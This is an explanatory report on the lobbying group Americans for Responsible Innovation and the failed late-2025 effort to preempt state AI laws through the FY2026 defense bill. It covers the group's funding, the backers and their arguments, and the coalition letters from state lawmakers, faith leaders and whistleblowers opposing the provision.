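# Americans for Responsible Innovation and the fight over state AI laws in the 2026 US defense bill

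## Who ARI is and how the dispute over state AI laws began

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. that lobbies for safeguards on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 it campaigned against an attempt by House Republican leaders and the White House to override state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law without the provision. An earlier version, which ARI had also worked against, failed in the Senate in July 2025.

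### What preemption would do to a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress had passed no general law on AI by 2025, so states had been writing their own.

Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act in August 2024 to bar employers from using AI in employment decisions if it results in discrimination against a protected group, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for such a group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in these decisions.

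A moratorium is the form of preemption that bars states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. If Congress imposed one, the Illinois amendment would remain law, but the state could not enforce it until the moratorium ended, and no federal rule on hiring software would replace it. Under a federal standard, Congress would write its own rule for AI in hiring, which would displace the Illinois one. Workers in Illinois might end up with more protection or less, but they would have some, and so would workers in states that have passed no such law. Congress can also set a minimum standard and let states add to it.

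There is a serious case for one national rule. A company that offers the same AI product in fifty states has to satisfy the strictest state's rules, so a large state can in effect legislate for the others. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a summary of the committee's 2025 proposal, objected to this and warned that an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws could cost the United States its lead over China. ARI concedes a good deal of this. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the group, Haykel (2025) wrote that preemption could spare startups and smaller firms high compliance costs and give businesses and consumers clearer law. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026) that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is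 a natural part of our constitutional order." The dispute is mostly over whether Congress should preempt state rules before it has written any of its own.

### ARI's founders and money

Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023, according to the group's About page, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later held senior civilian posts at the Pentagon. Gastfriend, the executive director, had founded a health technology startup. When ARI launched publicly in March 2024, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) promised in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* to do bipartisan work on national security, current harms such as algorithmic bias, and dangers that might appear as AI improves.

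ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt nonprofit that can lobby without a spending cap. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it does not have to name them publicly.

ARI was still small in 2024. Its tax return for that year, which the data site Siviq republishes, shows eight employees and spending of $2.59 million. Revenue was $5.24 million, about ten times the 2023 figure, though at year's end ARI was still waiting for $3.1 million in pledges and grants. Carson drew no pay and worked about ten hours a week; he was also president of the University of Tulsa until May 2025, when he left to concentrate on AI. ARI spent a large share of its budget on lobbying Congress. It paid two outside firms $467,500, and in its disclosure for the third quarter alone, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported total lobbying expenses of $230,000. Its in-house lobbyists were Douglass Calidas, once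 chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former senior counselor at the White House budget office.

When ARI launched, its founders wrote that individuals, not industry, funded it. Its About page now also names the institutions Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action, alongside individual donors who include both founders. ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and non-US entities. The page does not say how much each supporter gives, and the public copy of ARI's tax return omits donors' names and amounts, so outsiders cannot tell who gives the most.

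Of ARI's funders, Coefficient Giving is the one that draws political criticism. The grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are among the largest donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and has long seen advanced AI as a potential catastrophe. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by the "Doomer Industrial Complex," his term for a shadow network of effective altruists. Sacks was attacking a network of funders rather than ARI in particular, but his accusation also implicates ARI because Coefficient Giving funds it.

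ARI has publicly answered doubts about its funding in general terms, saying that it operates "fully independently of our donors." Grantmakers choose groups whose outlook they share, so the funding is fair evidence that ARI and its donors have a common view of AI risk, but it does little to show that a donor dictated ARI's position on any particular bill.

### Carson's second role

Carson also helps lead Public First, a political organization that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. He and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded it in 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman have backed Leading the Future.

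Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), is at the center of Public First. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) linked it to three PACs, one for Republican candidates, one for Democrats and one for both. Carson runs the Democratic PAC and Stewart runs the Republican one, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks political spending. The Republican PAC registered on November 25, 2025, during the fight over the defense bill.

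Public First's money has drawn sharper criticism than ARI's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026, and that April it was the group's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic's terms bar the use of its gift to influence federal elections, so Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that at least $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs must have come from donors whom the public cannot identify. That is awkward for a group that lists transparency among its main demands of AI companies. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. One person who had given openly to the PACs told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." Such arrangements are common in Washington, although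 Leading the Future discloses its own donors.

ARI and Public First are separate organizations. ARI lobbies officials and publishes policy research, while Public First spends on elections. ARI refuses corporate money, but that policy does not bind Public First. ARI also has its own small PAC, which reported a balance of about $19,500 (ARI PAC, 2026).

Carson runs both organizations. In July 2026 he led a letter to President Trump as ARI's president, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*, and spoke to CNBC as the head of Public First Action. A critic can fairly point out that Anthropic, an AI company, helps fund Public First Action. But Anthropic's gift came after Congress had finished with the 2026 defense bill, so it cannot have paid for ARI's 2025 campaign against preemption.

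### The first fight: the 2025 tax and spending bill

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws in the spring of 2025, through President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House version barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It made exceptions for laws that remove obstacles to AI, for federal law and state laws of general application, and for provisions that carry criminal penalties.

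The package moved through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real bearing on the budget. A flat ban on state laws is hard to justify under that rule. The Senate Commerce Committee's June 5 text instead would have required states to pause their AI rules if they wanted their share of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a federal fund for extending internet service. The text also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

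ARI published its analysis of the two versions the next day. Haykel took sixteen enacted state laws and estimated whether each would survive. Six would likely fall, the Illinois hiring law among them, eight might, and two would probably stand. A selection gives an idea of the range:

| State law | What it does | Haykel's estimate: would it fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems | Likely |
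| Utah AI Policy Act | Requires disclosure in some cases when consumers deal with generative AI | Likely |
| California AB 2013 | Makes developers publish an outline of their training data | Likely |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Prohibits unauthorized AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness | Possibly |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Restricts addictive algorithmic feeds for minors | Possibly |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 | Stops state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public | Unlikely |

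The main finding was that both texts defined an automated decision system broadly, as almost any computation that turns data into a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences a human decision. On a plain reading, that definition covers social media feeds and the profiling that state privacy laws regulate, though Haykel granted that the drafters probably did not intend this. Five of the sixteen laws had Republican lead sponsors, which helps explain why the moratorium had opponents in both parties.

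The paper is advocacy, and its numbers need careful reading. Haykel picked the sixteen laws as case studies, so six out of sixteen is not an estimate for state AI laws in general. The eight doubtful cases depend on how courts would read the text, and the open question varies. For the New York, Connecticut and Utah laws that protect minors online, the question is whether the definitions of AI cover social media. For a Wisconsin law on political advertisements, it is whether a rule about what AI produces counts as regulating AI itself. Tennessee could argue that its act only closes a gap in an older statute on the right of publicity. Illinois could try the same argument, since its hiring rule amends a general civil rights law, but Haykel rated that law as likely to fall without discussing the point. Even without the hiring rule, an Illinois employer whose software discriminated would have faced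 the older ban on discrimination, which is plainly a general law.

Haykel also judged that the House and Senate versions could have similar practical effects. That was reasonable for the June 5 text, which put broadband subsidies at risk, but it is harder to defend for the revision that followed. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the revision created a new $500 million fund for AI deployment, and only states that chose to take a share would have to pause their AI laws for ten years. A state could therefore have kept enforcing its laws by declining the money, which would be about $10 million per state if divided evenly.

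Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that the ban had been shortened to five years by the time it failed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it from the bill. The nonprofit Public Citizen had counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked. The Senate was less hostile to preemption than the margin suggests, since the 99 votes must include nearly all the Republicans on the Commerce Committee, which had put the idea forward. State lawmakers did not take the result as final, and Bloomberg Law expected the technology industry to keep lobbying.

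MacKenzie described ARI's part in the defeat in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a press statement from the following November. According to the statement, ARI "helped to organize" one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped gather more than 25,000 petitions from voters. These are ARI's own figures, and "helped" leaves room for other organizers. They are good evidence that ARI was active and well connected, but they don't show how many senators' votes it changed.

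### How a measure can enter the defense bill late

The next attempt, in November 2025, used the NDAA. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it is considered a must-pass bill and is an attractive place to attach unrelated measures. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version, and each chamber normally passes its own. Negotiators, mainly the leaders of those committees, then write a compromise text, and both chambers vote on it.

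Neither chamber's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 contained AI preemption, as MacKenzie pointed out. Negotiators could still add it, though. In a formal conference committee, they may negotiate only the points on which the two versions differ. But in several recent years Congress has skipped the formal conference. Leaders negotiate in private and bring the result to the floor as a new text, to which those limits do not apply. They can add a provision that neither chamber has voted on, provided the negotiators accept it and enough members would rather pass it than lose the defense bill.

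In July, opponents could strike the moratorium with an amendment on the Senate floor. Senators can rarely amend a compromise text, so opponents have to keep the measure out before the text appears, often without having seen a draft. They do have one advantage they lacked under reconciliation, because the NDAA ordinarily needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Neither party had 60 seats, so a provision that lost Democratic votes could put the whole bill at risk.

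## The proposal for the defense bill and its backers

House and Senate leaders hoped to agree on a compromise text of the defense bill before Thanksgiving, November 27. On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, that Republican leaders might use the bill to override state AI laws. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said, in a story that also appears in Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025). That evening Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the idea "a poison pill" and promised to block it, according to Lima-Strong's *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (2025).

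### November 17 to December 2

President Trump endorsed the plan on Tuesday evening, calling on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and telling Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* noted that Trump had made no direct public statement during the first fight. Republicans who had voted to strike the moratorium in July would now have to defy him openly. Trump reportedly wrote the post hours after a meeting with Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, according to Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*. Leamer posted a picture of himself at the White House that day, which confirms the visit but doesn't show that it prompted the post.

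The White House also had a plan that did not need Congress, a draft executive order that leaked on Wednesday. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* includes the full text. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the draft relied on lawsuits and withholding federal funds. The attorney general would have had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department would have listed the laws it considered onerous and denied those states a share of the broadband money left over after network construction. GovTech's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* puts that money at about $21 billion. The Federal Communications Commission would have considered a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission would have explained when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal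 ban on deceptive practices.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began using the draft to threaten Congress, Transformer reported. On Thursday House Republican leaders reportedly asked the White House to hold it back to give them more time to negotiate. Trump had planned to sign it on Friday, November 21, but did not. Nguyen, in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, attributed the delay to a backlash among Trump's own supporters, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Both explanations may be right. The following Monday Trump instead signed an uncontroversial order on AI in scientific research.

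The leaders of the Armed Services Committees were a more immediate obstacle. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said he was opposed. His Senate counterpart, Roger Wicker, told reporters he had not "been focusing on" the issue. Representative Rob Wittman, another Republican on the House committee, predicted that preemption would stay out of the bill. He shared the industry's dislike of a patchwork of state rules but did not want to remove those rules without a thoughtful framework to replace them.

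*Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that the White House and its allies kept pushing for the proposal over the Thanksgiving recess. They seem to have made little progress. On December 1 House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said that the proposal had not yet reached the party leaders, who would normally settle a dispute of this kind. By the next day Rogers was saying the idea had "lost its momentum," and Scalise gave up on using the defense bill to pass it.

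### What the provision would have said

Republican leaders never published the text of the provision. MacKenzie complained in the first week that the public did not know its scope or how long it would last, and on December 2 The Daily Signal still described the precise language as unknown. The available details come from people who told reporters about drafts.

The bluntest version of the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without creating a federal framework. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the failed proposal this way but did not quote a draft. Schatz understood it the same way. He said he could imagine a federal standard that preempted the states, but this proposal meant telling them to do nothing "until we figure it out." Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, reported that the block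 would have lasted a decade. The House's tax bill had set that term the previous spring, but without a text from November, there is no way to confirm that it carried over.

Other drafts would have added federal rules. Several proposals were circulating on November 20, according to multiple sources in Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). One copied language from California's new AI safety law and another had a limited form of preemption, but all were still changing. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, also mentioned proposals with a narrow set of federal standards. These reports are decent evidence that such drafts existed, but not that Scalise or Sacks had settled on one.

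The California law, SB 53, makes large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) publish safety frameworks, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and report safety incidents. If Congress had copied it into federal law and preempted other state AI laws, the largest companies would have kept those duties, but states would have lost the power to require more. That would have been an odd result for the White House, whose draft order criticized SB 53 as "complex and burdensome."

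Negotiators may also have discussed exemptions. A single unnamed source in TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* said the talks had focused on narrowing the provision so that states might keep authority over areas such as children's safety and transparency. This is thin evidence, but it fits Trump's post, in which he promised a standard that "protects children," and Senate Majority Leader John Thune's on-the-record statement on December 2 that the White House was still trying to find something that "preserves states' rights." Scalise apparently abandoned the plan before its backers had agreed on what it would include.

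### The politicians, companies and trade groups behind it

People familiar with the discussions said Sacks and Scalise led the drive, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, pressed the case for the White House and would have had a role in nearly every part of the draft order. Scalise was to find a bill that could carry the measure, and Everett reported that House leaders were looking for one at Trump's request. Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, had championed the July moratorium. The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported that he and Scalise had shown preemption language to other members. Cruz was more reserved in public. "The president is pressing forward," he told reporters. "We'll see what happens."

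Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state AI rules. Bloomberg's story on the defeat blamed it on the failure of a "powerful coalition of tech companies" to persuade lawmakers, and named these four among the losers. But it did not tie any of them to a particular meeting, letter or draft. Support for a federal standard is also compatible with disliking a bare moratorium, so the evidence for each company needs separate treatment:

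- **Andreessen Horowitz** has the closest documented connection, because it backs Leading the Future, which campaigned for preemption that month. In September the firm had also published a legal argument that the Constitution limits how far states can burden interstate commerce. Transformer noticed a close resemblance in the draft order, though that does not show that the firm helped write it.
- **OpenAI** is connected mainly through its president, Greg Brockman, who backs Leading the Future. His support is not the same as lobbying by the company.
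- **Google and Meta** joined Andreessen Horowitz and Microsoft in the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a new advocacy group that launched the same week. Its remit is the whole AI industry, and membership alone does not show that either company lobbied for the defense bill provision.

Lobbying disclosures could not fully settle the matter because companies report one quarterly total for all their federal lobbying. Even a filing that lists the NDAA does not show how much a company spent on this part of it.

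Among trade groups, the US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium while the defense bill was still a possible vehicle, according to S&P Global (2025). NetChoice, which represents internet companies, had backed the earlier moratorium, according to Feiner's *Republicans are looking for a way to bring back the AI moratorium*. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) later signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress from free-market and industry groups, as did Build American AI, Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The letter is dated January 28, 2026, after Congress had finished with the defense bill, so it is good evidence of what these groups wanted but not of what they did in November.

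### Leading the Future's money

Leading the Future had launched in August with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its other backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway. The super PAC planned to spend tens of millions on the 2026 midterm elections, so the $100 million is a poor measure of what the industry spent on preemption. Its offshoot Build American AI runs ads about legislation and, as a nonprofit, does not have to disclose its donors.

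On November 24 the two groups began a campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. They planned to spend $10 million on the campaign, which would include television, digital and social media advertisements and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to a memo described in CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* had reported that Build American AI would spend eight figures (at least $10 million) on advertising by the spring. The two reports may describe the same money.

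Even so, the budget was nearly four times what ARI spent on everything in 2024. The announcement did not mention the defense bill by name, but 10,000 calls in the week of Thanksgiving would have reached Congress just as negotiators were finishing it. Leamer told TechCrunch that his group supported preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI, arguing that existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough. The campaign's "uniform" policy could therefore have meant a moratorium on state AI laws with no new federal protections to replace them.

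The super PAC might also have influenced members who feared becoming its next target. It had just chosen its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on safety at the largest AI companies. Transformer thought the threat could change votes. A month earlier, though, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had said there was only weak evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that inspired Leading the Future, had swung elections. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds ARI.

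### The case for preemption

The backers have a stronger case than the rushed attempt to enact their proposal suggests. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, had laid it out for a House subcommittee in September. Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce. Like the Senate Commerce Committee, he objected to large states setting policy for the whole country, and he added that state laws define even basic terms such as "high risk" AI differently. State officials also lack the classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge whether a model threatens national security. Compliance costs fall hardest on startups, so state rules aimed at powerful companies can protect those companies from competition.

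Some Democrats also worry about each state writing its own AI rules. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado endorsed a federal moratorium, although he had signed his own state's AI law. The governors of Connecticut and New York complained about the separate state rules but did not go as far as Polis.

Preemption also has plenty of precedent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress preempted state laws on new technologies, its main aims were to keep a national industry from fragmenting, restrain outlier states and draw on federal expertise. Backers make all three arguments about AI. But not all of Thierer's examples support a moratorium. For medical devices and railroad safety, Congress limited state rules and had a federal regulator to write national ones. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is closer to a moratorium. It barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and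 supporters can point to the internet's growth while the ban was in force. Opponents can point out that Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

Thierer's preferred remedy was also more careful than a blanket ban. Congress would preempt state rules on frontier models and on mandatory bias audits, and federal standards bodies would oversee frontier safety. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. He accepted a moratorium as an alternative. The groups behind the January letter argued that a temporary moratorium would give Congress time to write a lasting framework. That is reasonable if Congress then writes the framework, but a moratorium would not require Congress to do so, and companies content with the pause would have less reason to press for a framework.

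### How well the figures hold up

Backers most often cited the number of state bills. Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending, and the draft executive order had the same figure, but most bills never pass. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed preemption, said that 38 states enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025. TechCrunch gave a similar count and cited a study that found 69 percent of those laws put no requirements on AI developers. About thirty therefore regulate developers, although some of the others bind businesses that use AI. The figure of 1,000 thus greatly exaggerates the burden of the laws in force. This does not refute the argument about large states, however, because that argument depends on only one demanding law in California.

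The argument about small firms is plausible, but the January letter gives no estimate of their costs, and the argument fits some laws much better than others. SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, and the RAISE Act also targeted the largest companies. The argument fits Colorado's law better, since that law covers both developers and users of "high-risk" systems and so reaches well beyond the big laboratories.

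In a November 21 letter to congressional leaders, the California Attorney General (2025) answered the claim about competitiveness by writing that the state was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This shows that California's earlier technology laws, such as its privacy act, did not drive the industry away. But it is weak evidence about SB 53, which had not yet taken effect, and a company's location matters little if it must follow California's rules to sell there. Trump's warning that China would "easily catch us" is also poorly supported, because it depends on how much state laws would slow American developers, and he offered no estimate of that.

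CCIA gave the largest figure, estimating that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global reported that the savings would come from cheaper procurement and from higher tax revenue in an AI-driven productivity boom. For the estimate to hold, state laws would have to suppress much of that boom, and companies would have to pass their savings on compliance to the government. Both are possible, but few state laws bind developers, so an effect of $60 billion a year is hard to believe. Nobody outside the negotiations knew whether the defense bill provision would have lasted the ten years that the estimate assumes.

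## ARI's statements and its coalition partners

ARI responded the same week Scalise disclosed the plan. Eric Gastfriend, its executive director, called a last-minute push against state laws on children, workers and consumers "a total non-starter," according to MacKenzie's press statement. He predicted "broad-based opposition" and described the maneuver as "the worst kind of backroom politics." His prediction was fairly likely to prove right, since ARI had helped assemble more than 130 groups against the summer moratorium and few of them had reason to change their minds.

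Brad Carson's statement on the evening of November 19 was about the leaked executive order, not the defense bill. MLex's *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order* (2025) reported it just after 7 p.m. Washington time. Carson called the draft "obvious overreach" and said that forcing preemption would be "a massive blow" to state laws on children's safety, workers and privacy, as MacKenzie reported in *Trump Admin Leaks Draft AI Law Preemption Exec Order*. On December 2, S&P Global published the same remark in an article about both the order and the defense bill.

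Parts of that release were imprecise. Carson said that "Congress explicitly rejected" preemption tied to broadband money, but only the Senate had rejected it, by a vote of 99–1, and the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. MacKenzie described the draft order as a ban on state regulation, but a state could have kept enforcing its laws if it was willing to risk a lawsuit and the loss of its broadband money.

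From November 24, ARI's releases also directed readers to NoAILawBan.org. In *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, MacKenzie called the site a "live tracker of lawmakers and thought leaders speaking out" but did not say who ran it. Such a tracker can show a hesitant member of Congress that colleagues have already objected, but this one covered only opponents, so nobody could use it to predict a vote.

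ARI also had paid lobbyists. Legis1 (2026), a political data service, put ARI's federal lobbying spending at $2.81 million since April 2024. It listed $600,000 for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 for Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 for Navigators Global. Legis1 did not give separate figures for the last quarter of 2025 or for spending against preemption, so the cost of ARI's defense bill campaign is unclear. Neil Hill Global Strategies also registered to lobby for ARI, but Legis1 dates that contract to January 9, 2026, after the fight over the bill.

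### ARI's argument and the backers' replies

Gastfriend could not quote the provision because its drafters had published no text. Backers could reply that private negotiation is normal for the defense bill, though it leaves most members no chance to change the wording. The secrecy also weakened ARI's claims, since Gastfriend could not know which state laws the provision would affect. He partly allowed for this by saying a hasty measure "threatens to block" them.

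Unrelated measures get into the defense bill every year, which is an obvious answer to the complaint that the process avoided debate. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reports that negotiators were also haggling over sanctions relief and federal housing policy. But the plan was irregular even by the bill's loose standards. Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, said negotiators customarily add such a measure when the "four corners" agree, meaning the senior Republican and Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. Rogers understood that they had not agreed on this one.

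ARI's warning about lost protections fits some groups better than others. In analyzing the summer texts, Haykel had found that the Illinois hiring law was likely to fall, while New York's law for minors and Tennessee's law for artists only might. In November, reported talk of an exemption for children's safety made the risk to children's laws even harder to judge, though ARI had no written exemption to rely on. Gastfriend's reference to "workers facing automation" is hard to match to a law, since the Illinois hiring law would do little for someone who loses a job to automation.

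ARI's most serious objection was that states would lose their rules without federal ones to replace them. Carson only hinted at this, saying that the public did not want "a wild west for Big Tech," but ARI's allies developed the argument at length. Trump's answer was the promised federal standard, but none was close to ready. Representative Ted Lieu and a bipartisan House task force were preparing a package of AI bills, which TechCrunch expected to take months, if not years. Unless the defense bill provision contained its own rules, there would have been a gap between the loss of state rules and the arrival of federal ones.

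Some backers of preemption thought a regulatory gap would do little harm. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, the R Street fellow credited America's lead in digital technology to decisions by Congress in the 1990s that let the technology be "born free" of heavy regulation. On this view, existing general laws can deal with most harms from AI. In Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), more than 250 organizations argued that states often cannot enforce those laws without knowing how an AI system works, and that preemption would remove the state rules that make companies disclose it. That is a strong reason to keep disclosure rules, though not necessarily every state AI law.

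Ruth Whittaker of Third Way, a center-left think tank, agreed with Trump that the country needed one federal standard. But in Third Way's *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025), she said the draft order and Scalise's effort had "missed the mark."

### The three letters ARI publicized

On November 24, ARI publicized a letter to Congress from lawmakers in 43 states. The lawmakers called the states "laboratories of democracy" that needed the flexibility to deal with new problems, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). CIO Dive quoted them as writing that a ban would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses." The signers were defending their own authority, but they also said they regularly heard from constituents about online harms and AI-enabled scams.

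MacKenzie gave the number of signers as more than 290, but the party breakdown in the same release (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one Independent) adds up to 280, the count that MLex and CIO Dive also used. Late signatures might explain the gap, but MacKenzie did not mention any, so 280 is the safer figure. That is about 4 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. The 103 Republicans matter more than the total because they opposed a plan that their own party's president had just endorsed.

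MacKenzie did not say who organized the lawmakers' letter. ARI said it had helped organize a similar letter in the summer. It may have helped organize this one too, but its only documented role in November was publicizing it.

The same day, ARI publicized a second letter, from religious leaders. The Word & Wisdom coalition led the letter, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. The copy on ARI's website has 43 signature entries, a few of them joint (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Nineteen of the signers are rabbis, and others lead the National Association of Evangelicals, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group. Most signed as individuals, so they may not speak for their whole denominations.

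The faith leaders argued that the people closest to a community often understand its needs best, and that state experiments could later form the basis of national policy. They wrote that a ban on state rules "would not create order. It would create silence," because it would shut local lawmakers and religious communities out of decisions about schools, hospitals and homes. They supported a strong federal framework only if it would strengthen the states' role and not replace it. Carson has been more flexible, accepting preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. A compromise that satisfied ARI might therefore have lost these allies' support.

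The National Whistleblower Center led the third letter, dated December 2. Ten organizations and seven individuals signed it, according to the full text in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). ARI did not sign, and its documented role was again publicity. In *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie wrote that the signers included "many former and current employees at leading AI labs" and named Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Todor Mihaylov Markov. "Many" exaggerates, since only seven individuals signed and two of them, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, are university professors.

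The whistleblowers made a legal argument that ARI's own statements had not. Laws against retaliation often protect employees who report a violation of some other law, so their value depends on what the other laws prohibit. The signers said that preemption would do damage in three ways:

- **Standards.** State AI laws define many of the risks that an employee can report. Without them, there would be fewer recognized violations.
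- **Protection for reporting violations.** Many states protect corporate whistleblowers by statute, and common law in 47 states protects employees who report breaches of state public policy. Those protections would survive on paper, but employees would be left with a right to report violations of AI laws that no longer existed.
- **Protection for warnings about catastrophe.** California's SB 53 covers employees who warn of catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a law. The signers considered this essential because the most dangerous practices may not be illegal yet.

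The point about catastrophic risk is the most persuasive, because ordinary whistleblower laws may not cover warnings about it. But SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so Californians would have lost a protection they were about to gain. The signers went too far in claiming that preemption would "eliminate any safety standards for AI." The House's summer text had exempted laws of general application, and if the new provision did the same, employees could still have reported discrimination or fraud. The signers also did not consider whether a court might still protect someone who reported a violation of a state AI law that a moratorium had left on the books.

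The signers also refused to accept preemption in exchange for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill they supported. They argued that employees would then be risking their careers to report conduct that no AI law prohibited and no state could punish. But by the signers' own account, the bill also covers safety concerns and security vulnerabilities, so it would have had some value even without state AI laws. The refusal was timely because one of the drafts that reporters heard about in November borrowed language from SB 53 and might have offered some protections in return for preemption. Still, the letter was probably too late to affect the defense bill, since Scalise gave up the same day.

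### Opponents who worked separately

Some of the largest efforts had no documented connection to ARI. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, convened the coalition of more than 250 organizations that wrote to Congress on November 19. Its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and two AI safety groups, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, as signatories, but does not list ARI. The faith leaders and whistleblowers addressed their letters to party leaders. Demand Progress also wrote to the four senior members of the Armed Services Committees, who were central to negotiating the compromise text. It claimed to have "led a campaign" against an earlier moratorium too, so ARI is not the only group with a claim to credit.

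A day later, AFL-CIO president Elizabeth Shuler (2025) wrote to House members on behalf of 64 unions representing nearly 15 million workers. She argued that employers were using AI to cut jobs and undermine workers' rights, and that states had to keep the power to respond while Congress failed to act. She made a fuller case about automation than Gastfriend, who mentioned it only briefly.

Democratic senators had more direct leverage because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. In a November 20 letter from Senator Markey's office, they told colleagues that Democrats had "direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted" and urged them to oppose any defense bill that included it.

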